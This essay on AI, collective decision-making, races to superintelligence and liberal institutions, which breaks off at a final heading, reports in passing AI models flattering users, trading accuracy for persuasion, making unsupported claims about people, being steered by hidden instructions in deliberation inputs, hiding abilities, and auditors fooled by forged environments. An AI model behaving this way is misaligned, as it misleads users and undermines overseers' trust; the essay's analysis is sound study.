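AI tools may become less accurate when they are made more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Models persuaded people most effectively by packing the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion generally made those claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information,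 its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Conversations of this kind can also change votes. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects were closer to ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Participants were paid to talk to an AI about politics. Most voters wouldn't sit through such a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, but they might with an assistant they already used every day.

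Campaigns and governments have already used AI to deceive. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a recorded message in an AI copy of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. In October 2025 the US Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an AI-made video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking words he had really said in an interview with Punchbowl News. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked website that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published far more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as before.

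Flattery by AI models is less dramatic but may do more harm to decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again, so a company that trains its models to please customers has little reason to stop. Such a model may tell a minister that a plan for regulating AI is sound even when it isn't.

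Forethought suggests publishing tests of these habits. In one, a tester describes the same dispute twice, swapping the names of the companies, to see whether a model favours its own maker. Another would ask the model for the same judgment twice, once when a yes would flatter the user and once when a no would. Developers tend to improve what people measure, so these tests could help even if few customers read the scores.

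### Why the internet disappointed

The internet once seemed likely to make societies much wiser, but Raymond Douglas has conceded that people are still far from making full use of it. A commenter on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* who had been online since the early 1990s offered an explanation. The early internet was surprisingly cooperative, and people cared about their reputations. Then companies began measuring how long users stayed and how often they returned, and Facebook learned that anger kept them engaged. The commenter thought that AI models were at an early stage of the same process, and that commercial and national security pressures would soon push them much further.

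The evidence on flattery fits this explanation well, but it also suggests that the technology was only part of the problem. Wikipedia uses the same internet as Facebook, and has remained useful without advertising or any need to keep readers angry. A tool's effect on public knowledge may depend heavily on who pays for the tool and what they want in return.

Douglas expects today's models to make things both better and worse by default. The most relevant reply for ASI is that much of the benefit would come from helping powerful decision-makers understand their situation and work together. That is easier than repairing all public debate, and a few well-informed leaders might be enough to redirect AI. But it is less ambitious than making society wiser, and the public would depend on those leaders' judgment and good intentions.

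### Who uses the tools

Goldhaber and Sourbut think getting people to use such tools is plausibly the biggest challenge, and say they have a long list of earlier knowledge projects that achieved very little. A commenter on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) pointed out that people have repeatedly built systems for adding notes to any web page. Almost nobody installs them. Even ad blockers, which most people would enjoy having, have reached only about 30% of internet users after decades.

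Another commenter proposed building the tools into AI assistants, so that people wouldn't have to install anything. Community Notes spread in much the same way, because X showed the notes to people who already used the site. By March 2026, X's records listed about 1.4 million people who had enrolled to write or rate notes.

Forecasting and scenario tools are more likely to reach governments and companies first. Forethought points out that even if a tool would benefit the organisation as a whole, someone inside has to risk their reputation and budget on it, and that person may not want a tool that could show their earlier advice was wrong.

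Britain has run Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for civil servants, since 2020. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of the research organisation RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, combines crowd forecasts with scenario planning for policymakers. But fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* notes that governments have experimented with many such methods and know much less about how well they work.

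There seems to be no well-documented case in which an AI forecasting or fact-checking tool changed a major government decision. The nearest example is Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking on its platforms in the United States and adopt a version of Community Notes instead. This shows that a tool can spread quickly when one powerful person wants it, but Meta was choosing which tool to use rather than acting on a tool's findings.

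Governments could test, at fairly low cost, whether the tools affect their decisions. Before each important decision about AI, officials could write down what they intended to do, consult a forecasting system, and record whether they changed their minds. They could publish the records once they were no longer sensitive. Without such records, there might be no evidence that a forecast had changed a decision, even when it had.

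## Can AI tools help rivals and publics reach agreement?

Even if forecasting tools worked perfectly, and the heads of two leading AI companies both knew that a race to ASI would leave them worse off, they might still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game shows why. In the version that allows for the danger of a race, each company gets 3 points if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for slowing down alone. Each company still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point. Neither company is mistaken about the facts, so explaining the game to them won't help.

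Now suppose that they agree to slow down, and that each has a probability p of catching the other if it cheats. The victim responds at once by racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Restraint holds if

3 ≥ 4(1 − p) + p,

which means that p must be at least 1/3. That sounds easy, but 4 is a modest prize. If winning alone is worth V, then p must be at least (V − 3) / (V − 1).

| Value of winning alone | Chance of detection needed |
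|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 98% |

An agreement depends on how well the parties can check on each other and how much they believe they would gain by winning. A government that expects superintelligent AI to bring permanent military supremacy would need almost perfect inspection before it trusted a rival that expected the same.

Better evidence can help by changing these beliefs. Suppose a company comes to think there's a 40% chance that its ASI would escape its control and leave it with nothing. A prize of 4 then has an expected value of 2.4, less than the 3 the company gets from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to cheat. It still needs to know that its rival has reached the same conclusion, because slowing down alone earns 0.

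Fear of the race itself is a less reliable deterrent. If both companies thought they would each lose 10 points in a race, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a prize of 20 would fall from 89% to 57%, because a cheater who got caught would lose more. But the victim would do better to give up and take 0 than to race and lose 10, so the cheater might not believe the victim's threat to race. The victim would need some other response, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

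Inspectors also have to catch cheating before the cheater wins, and avoid false alarms. If false alarms end the agreement one time in ten when both sides are honest, the value of keeping it falls from 3 to 2.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a prize of 4 rises from 33% to 40%.

### Negotiators, inspectors and monitors

AI might make deals easier to find and cheating easier to catch. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several tools for this. One is an AI negotiator, which would work roughly as follows:

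1. Each party briefs its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about anything it's unsure of.
2. The delegates talk privately to a neutral mediating system that a third party runs.
3. The mediator looks for deals that everyone would accept, without passing on what it has heard.
4. Each delegate brings back a proposal and explains what it would cost to get more.

For example, one AI company might care mainly about its revenue and another about keeping its technical lead. Both might accept a limit on training new models if they could keep selling their existing ones, but neither would want to admit this first.

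Each party has to trust its delegate to pursue its real interests rather than tell it what it wants to hear, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Both parties also have to trust the mediator to be neutral and keep secrets. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today. It also cites impossibility theorems showing that parties will sometimes gain by misleading even the best mediator, so the realistic aim is to make bluffing rarely worthwhile.

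Some early evidence on AI mediators comes from Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, in which 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. An AI model played the buyer, and the mediator was another AI, a novice human or nobody. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novice humans did and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only marginal evidence that it helped people reach better joint deals. These results are encouraging, but governments that distrust each other over ASI have reasons for it that calmer conversation won't remove.

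Confidential inspection addresses those reasons more directly. Two parties would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether a company had trained any model above a certain size. The auditor would read all the company's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers and how confident it was that nobody had misled it. The operators would then delete the data. This might have helped with the test ban, which was delayed because the Soviet Union regarded inspections as spying.

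Both sides would have to trust that the auditor was running the agreed software and couldn't leak or keep anything else. The side asking the questions would also need to know the auditor was reading real records, not convincing forgeries. Forethought suggests building prototypes now that try to detect counterfeit environments, and studying how to prove to both parties what code is running on a computer in front of them. Even a perfect auditor couldn't inspect an undisclosed data centre, so somebody would still have to look for hidden ones from outside.

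It also matters who builds the auditor. The strongest models come from the companies that an agreement on ASI would bind, and none is likely to let a rival's model read its training code. Rivals could more easily agree on an older model that both sides had examined, but it would probably be easier to fool.

In Forethought's version of automated monitoring, software would run continuously inside a secure environment, comparing an institution's public claims with its internal records and alerting human overseers to discrepancies. Forethought thinks this could have prevented many of the hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in Britain's Post Office scandal, which arose from a faulty computer system. A regulator could use it to compare what an AI company says about safety with the company's own test results. The public would have to trust that the company was depositing all its records, and the company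 would have to trust that the software wouldn't expose its secrets or accuse it falsely. A basic version is feasible today for overseers who already have access to the data. Continuous access would probably require new laws, and catching an institution that doctors its records is much harder.

Someone must also decide whether a discrepancy breaks the agreement. Forethought proposes cheap AI arbitrators whose rulings courts would enforce, with appeals going to humans. Two companies in the same country could use such a system, but rival states have no court above them that can make the loser comply.

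Forethought expects businesses to adopt negotiation tools before diplomats do. It thinks confidential monitoring will need money from governments or philanthropists, because the costs come early and the benefits are spread widely. So confidential monitoring, the tool that would raise p the most, may be one of the last to arrive.

### When everyone has an agent

Giving each party its own AI delegate may make coordination worse. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people wanted different things from a shared resource. In some runs one agent served everyone, while in others each person had a separate agent and the agents could usually message one another.

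Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, separate agents got 30% of the best possible value out of a shared computing budget, compared with 64% for a single agent. In a fully booked clinic, they fitted in an urgent patient and rebooked the displaced patient 71% of the time, compared with 84% for a single agent. When groups ordered food or booked trips together, a single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

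Many of the failures seem similar to those of human committees. In the computing task, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before the relevant message reached it. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of those runs, though Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the poor results.

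Sharing information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using the model Sol saw the same record and completed an average of 6.0 out of eight jobs. When each agent also got a different number, the average rose to 7.25. When all nine got the same number, it fell to 5.1. The agents seem to have needed a way to make different choices more than they needed more shared evidence.

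Procedures worked well in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. Adding a lead agent to the computing task improved results at every group size, even when the lead could only advise. Clearer instructions raised the clinic's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's rate. When agents were stopped from completing an order while they had unread messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45% when the runs were simply repeated.

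These fixes would be easy to apply inside one company or ministry, but nobody has the authority to impose them on rivals, who would have to agree on them before their delegates could negotiate anything else. The experiments also don't show that AI delegates are worse than diplomats. Rival states would never share a single agent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't test human teams.

### Finding common ground

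AI may do better at helping citizens who disagree but aren't trying to defeat one another. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how patients, doctors and officials in the United States worked out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. People on both sides felt heard, but the process took 20 years.

The best-known attempt to speed this up is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants were put in groups of about five, and each privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many group statements,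 and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and competed with the machine. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The advantage is real but small, and the human mediators were crowdworkers who had some training and could earn a bonus, not professionals.

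After discussion through the machine, the gap between the larger and smaller camps in a group widened by about eight percentage points, as if roughly four people in every hundred had moved from the smaller camp to the larger. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

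The machine's drafts reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members, and the first drafts gave their views a weight of 29%. That weight rose to 36% after criticism.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opinion on ASI hasn't hardened as much as opinion on Brexit, which is a reason to hold such discussions early.

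These experiments took place in 2023 with a model that is now very old, so better drafting is surely possible. Later work has mostly found problems with the process around it:

- People may not want to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this the "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people were less willing to join a discussion that AI facilitated, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Such people would be badly missed in a debate about ASI.
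- Participants can manipulate the statement by hiding instructions to the AI in their contributions, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).
- Participants still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the limit, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people. That would save time, but people who hadn't thought about the question themselves might not accept the answer.

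Agreement is also a disputable aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to seek consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. In practice, a statement can also win wide support by being vague. Nearly everyone could endorse "AI should be developed responsibly" without agreeing on whether to stop a single training run.

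### From agreement to law in Taiwan

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in connecting such tools to government. In 2014 students and activists occupied government buildings over a trade deal with China, and officials then invited them to build a better way of consulting the public. The result, vTaiwan, uses software called Polis. People post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree.

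MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes a debate on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Within days, voters split into a group that supported Uber and another, about twice as large, that opposed it. Each side then tried to write statements that would win over the other, and almost all voters approved of seven of them. Some were vague, such as a call for a "fair regulatory regime", but others were specific enough to use, such as one on registering private passenger vehicles. The programmer and activist Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, took the seven statements into talks with Uber and taxi drivers, and the government adopted similar rules.

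By August 2018, vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 cases and said that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". That count includes the Uber rules and an act allowing small-scale financial experiments, but also a bill on selling alcohol online that never passed. Officials, merchants and child-safety groups had argued about online alcohol sales for about four years. About 450 people on vTaiwan agreed on recommendations within weeks, and the government sent a bill to parliament less than two months after the vTaiwan discussion started. Then a new president took office and withdrew all pending bills.

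*vTaiwan*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, notes that staff at the relevant agencies have to take part in the vTaiwan process. But the government doesn't have to act on the result. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that it had played no part in any major decision since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously". Madrid's platform did worse and produced one policy from 28,000 proposals.

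A later Taiwanese case is more hopeful. In 2024 the government held an online citizens' assembly on AI and the reliability of information, though the Ministry of Digital Affairs described the assembly's views only as "important references". Tang says that the government turned citizens' ideas into an anti-fraud law, which it drafted in May and parliament passed in July, and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Tang is a leading supporter of these methods, and much of the fall must be due to the duties the law placed on advertising platforms. Still, the law passed quickly and regulated large technology companies, although it had the backing of a government that wanted to act.

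Whoever runs a consultation can influence its result. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. The organisers choose the opening statements and decide which later ones to allow. The software always reports two to five groups, whatever the true divisions are. If an AI company and its critics each ran an honest consultation on ASI, the results could still differ a good deal.

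Taxi drivers and Uber also differed from rival nuclear powers because one government could impose rules on both. Libya is a closer comparison. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes how the United Nations mission there used such technology while working towards a ceasefire that leaders and the public on both sides would support. Public support could help leaders who fear looking weak if they compromise, but neither side could use the technology to check whether the other was secretly moving its troops.

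### Helping the wrong people agree

These tools could help any group whose members don't trust one another, and society benefits when some of those groups fail. A price-fixing cartel faces the same problem as the two AI companies. Each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, which is one reason cartels break up. A confidential auditor could prove to the members that nobody had cheated. Officers planning a coup have a similar problem, because any of them might betray the rest.

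Forethought raises this objection itself, and lists crime rings, coups and collusion between AI companies among the dangers. It mainly replies that coordination may be close to necessary for surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and that better coordination would also help everyone else resist plotters. Small cliques with clear interests already find it fairly easy to organise, so cheap tools might do more for large, scattered groups such as consumers and voters. But that depends on who gets the tools. Powerful negotiating systems may be expensive to run, in which case the rich would get the best ones first.

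Forethought also argues that somebody will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence the design. This is convincing for negotiation software, which businesses will pay for, but much less so for confidential monitoring, which Forethought doesn't expect commercial demand alone to produce. Confidential monitoring is the tool that an agreement on ASI most needs, but funding its development could also give it to plotters sooner.

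A pause agreed between AI companies would look rather like a cartel, since competitors would be promising one another to hold back a product. The most useful safeguard is probably to make the agreement public while keeping the inspected data private. Legislators could require auditing firms to tell a regulator about every agreement they monitor, and the regulator could refuse those that fixed prices or shut out competitors. A pause on ASI could survive being made public, unlike a coup plot. The rule would fail against plotters who could run their own auditor, so the designers of auditing systems would also have to make them hard to copy and use in secret. That may conflict with letting both sides of a treaty examine the code.

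## Whether a liberal order can restrain a technology

The third premise depends on institutions, because better judgment affects superintelligence only when someone turns it into decisions and enforces them. For example, a regulator that can strike down collusive agreements between AI companies needs legal powers, and somebody has to stop it from abusing them. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so much of this work would fall to a liberal order, and people disagree about how well a liberal order can do it.

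### Help or hindrance

Supporters of liberal institutions point out that critics can expose mistakes, that many people have the power to block a reckless project, and that law makes promises believable. The history of biological weapons fits this view. After a nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, Congress and the press began asking what else the army was doing. The next year President Nixon, who also doubted the military value of biological weapons, ended the American offensive programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and no newspaper, court or opposition party could make them tell the truth.

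*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) traces liberal government partly to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which placed Parliament above the king. Lenders then had more reason to expect repayment, and government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. A legal duty to pause could similarly make an AI company's promise to pause believable, because the directors couldn't drop it when a rival got ahead. Convincing a foreign rival is harder. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme, kept believing that the Americans were cheating too until he inspected their old sites in 1991.

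Critics reply that the same protections shield AI companies. A government under the rule of law can't close a business just because officials worry about its next product. It needs a statute, which opponents can lobby against, challenge in court or repeal after an election. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, Nielsen saw opponents make some good points and tell some outright lies. The governor vetoed the bill. Chinese regulators, by contrast, halted a record share sale by the financial company Ant Group in 2020, two days before trading was due to start. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the Communist Party's grip on the economy also gives it tighter control over AI.

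Nobody in China could stop the Communist Party if it decided to race to build ASI. A liberal government takes longer than the Party to halt a project and finds it harder to hide one. Liberal governments have usually been better at correcting visible harm than at preventing harm that people can't see, and with ASI a correction may come too late.

### Aligning the society

Researchers usually describe AI safety as a problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want. Nielsen thinks this leaves out most of the difficulty, because a safe system from one company doesn't stop another from building a dangerous one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group gave people two versions of Llama 2, an early Meta model, and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original usually refused to help, but the version without safeguards gave some participants nearly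 all the key information.

Nielsen therefore proposes aligning society so that its institutions and markets strongly favour protective technology over dangerous technology, while preserving liberal values. A society that managed this would pay for AI safety research, slow any AI work that got ahead of that research, and take the same approach to engineered viruses.

Markets sometimes restrain dangerous technologies. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and after three crashed within about a year, it never really recovered commercially. Other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this process a safety loop. It works quickly when a product kills its own customers, but badly when the harm is slow, is spread thinly or falls on someone else. For example, refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with CFCs, which damaged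 the ozone layer.

AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to make chatbots polite and reliable. Nielsen argues that this kind of safety can increase the danger, because it attracts customers whose money pays for more powerful systems. Most people at risk from ASI would be neither buyers nor sellers.

The standard remedy in economics for a product that harms others is to tax it by the amount of that harm. Nielsen thinks an AI danger tax is worth working on but extremely hard to set. The US government's estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Estimates for ASI would vary far more. If each life counts as $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people should be taxed $80 billion. If the chance is one in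 a hundred, the tax is $800 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output and amounts to a ban. Experts disagree about the risk by at least that much. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

There is some evidence that liberal societies can change in the way Nielsen wants. Manufacturers introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT with little oversight, but since about 1970 regulators in many countries have made new products much harder to launch. Nielsen suggests that this may partly explain why economic growth has slowed since then. If so, liberal societies have already given up some growth for safety, though the change has taken half a century. Nielsen concedes that the proposal is more useful for stating the problem than for solving it. It doesn't settle how strongly to favour protection or which liberal values must never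 be traded away.

### How much policing restraint would need

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from simple materials.

Bostrom hypothesises that if people keep inventing, they will eventually reach a level of technology at which devastation becomes extremely likely, unless the world develops policing intrusive enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he warns that it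 could help a tyrant.

Restraining ASI would require much less than this at first. In 2002, Bostrom especially doubted bans on technologies that don't need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, but training the most advanced AI takes scarce chips and very large data centres. Inspectors would have to watch a few chip factories and hundreds of data centres rather than people's homes. They would still need cooperation among all the countries with enough chips, which is much of the global governance Bostrom had in mind.

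The policing would have to become more intrusive over time. Nielsen notes that GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, but that within four years many freely available models were far better, and some cost relatively little to train. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve threefold each year and chips 1.5-fold. Suppose that training the first ASI would take 100,000 of today's best chips. At those rates, an equivalent training run would need about 1,100 chips three years later and about 54 after five years. If only chips improved, it would need about 13,000 after five years.

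Delaying ASI by two or three years might require little more than inspecting large data centres. Delaying it by decades would probably also require restricting research on algorithms. That would mean policing ideas, which is much harder to reconcile with free inquiry. The problem would be somewhat less severe if ASI needed many chips to run, because a small group could then operate only a few copies.

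Nielsen hopes that some surveillance can be compatible with liberal values, and cites a proposed system for DNA orders as an example. Software would screen each order in encrypted form and keep an encrypted record. If a new disease appeared, an independent authority could use a digital key, much like a search warrant, to find out who had ordered its DNA. Data centres could keep records of training runs in the same way.

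Encryption wouldn't help inspectors understand what they found. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century officer visiting the Manhattan Project. The officer would realise from its size and secrecy that it was important, but would have no idea why anyone was spinning uranium in centrifuges. Inspectors can also be a danger. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

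### The narrow corridor

A government strong enough to stop every private ASI project could also build its own ASI and use it against its citizens. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state too weak to protect people and a state too strong for them to resist. They call the first an absent Leviathan and the second a despotic Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for the state. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of an absent Leviathan, and China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as examples of a despotic one. Britain has stayed in the corridor because state and society grew stronger together.

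Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by letting officials monitor everyone in real time or by giving companies and private groups abilities that overwhelm the state. They recommend technical safeguards, adaptable rules and human oversight of automated agencies.

This fits Raymond Douglas's point that governments and democratic oversight of them would both have to become stronger. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists independent regulators, competitive markets and courts that protect rights as ways to keep a democracy in the corridor. But while competition prevents any one AI company from dominating, it also drives the race.

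Strength also includes the ability to act on information. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which AI helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A regulator with an excellent forecast of the danger from a new AI system could fail in the same way.

### Which way the order is moving

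Liberal institutions can't do much to restrain ASI if they are collapsing. The best-known measurements of their condition come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, which asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find a decline however they average the scores, but its size varies a lot with the method.

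| How countries count | Peak score | Fall by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. About 74% of people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and 7% live in liberal democracies. A liberal democracy in this sense requires fair elections, equality before the law, and an executive that courts and legislators can restrain, according to Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026).

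Some of these totals depend heavily on a few large countries. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so its reclassification as an autocracy accounts for most of the rise from 50% to 74%. A year earlier, according to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem put the share of people in liberal democracies at just under 12%. Most of the drop since then comes from the United States, which has lost that status and whose 343 million people make up about 4% of humanity. V-Dem marks some countries as in a "grey zone", too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence.

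Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries out of 100 based on analysts' answers to 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. It found that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, with 60 countries getting worse and 34 improving. V-Dem also reports a decline, but the agreement is only partly reassuring because both projects rely on expert judgment. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they could find little sign of such a bias, and that leaders can weaken courts and the press while still holding competitive elections.

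For ASI, democracy in the few countries able to build it matters more than the global average. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the US democracy score fell by 24% in a year, from 20th place to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues find that Congress's limits on the president fell by a third on the report's measure, to their weakest in over a century, though elections have held up. A president with few constraints could halt an ASI project quickly, but could also exempt a favoured company or drop the policy a year later. That weakens the main advantage liberal institutions were supposed to have, that others can rely on their promises.

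### When institutions no longer need people

Douglas hopes AI will lift societies to a safer level, but he also co-wrote one of the best-known arguments that it may do the opposite. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Voters and consumers can deliberately steer governments and companies. But governments also depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, which gives them money to spend and companies a reason to supply what they want.

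If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

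The usual remedies may move the problem without solving it. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people become dependent on a government that no longer relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions and speeding up democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

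If a ban covered only ASI, less capable AI could go on replacing workers during the delay. By the end, the public might have less power over whether to build ASI than it had at the start, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a delay.

Jedlička replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but little that would slow the decline, and they underrate the differences between countries. The European Union, for instance, might absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly. Technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better at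 organising.

People will surely resist, but they may not win. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run security forces could stop protests before they grow. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the next few years, while employers still need human workers.

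Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, but democracies treat them fairly well, largely because they vote. But they may be safer than a whole population without work would be, because workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Norway gets part of its income from oil but has one of the three highest scores on V-Dem's index. Unlike many other oil states, it was a well-established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. This suggests that a country can keep its institutions if they are strong before the money arrives. Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk (unlikely but terrible). The evidence seems to support this view better than the view that decline is nearly inevitable. Even a tail risk is a good reason to strengthen institutions before AI takes over most work.

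### Reforms that would help

A legislature could authorize a regulator to halt training for 90 days if a developer's tests showed an agreed warning sign, such as a system hiding its abilities. A court would review the order within a week, and only the legislature could extend it. This would let a liberal government act quickly without giving anyone a permanent power to close companies. The law would also have to cover military and intelligence projects, which would probably be the hardest part to pass, because otherwise it might just move the race inside the state.

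Large data centres could keep encrypted records, as Nielsen's example suggests, and inspectors could open them only with a warrant. As algorithms improved, legislators would have to decide whether to include smaller sites. If the law expired every few years, they would have to debate each extension in public, so that a system for watching a few hundred buildings didn't quietly become one for watching everybody.

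Governments could also give citizens voting shares in AI companies, held in each citizen's own name. A determined government could still take these away, but that would be harder than cutting a yearly state payment. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment account, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Citizens are in the best position to demand shares now, while companies and governments still need their work.

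## Did public alarm change AI development in autumn 2026?

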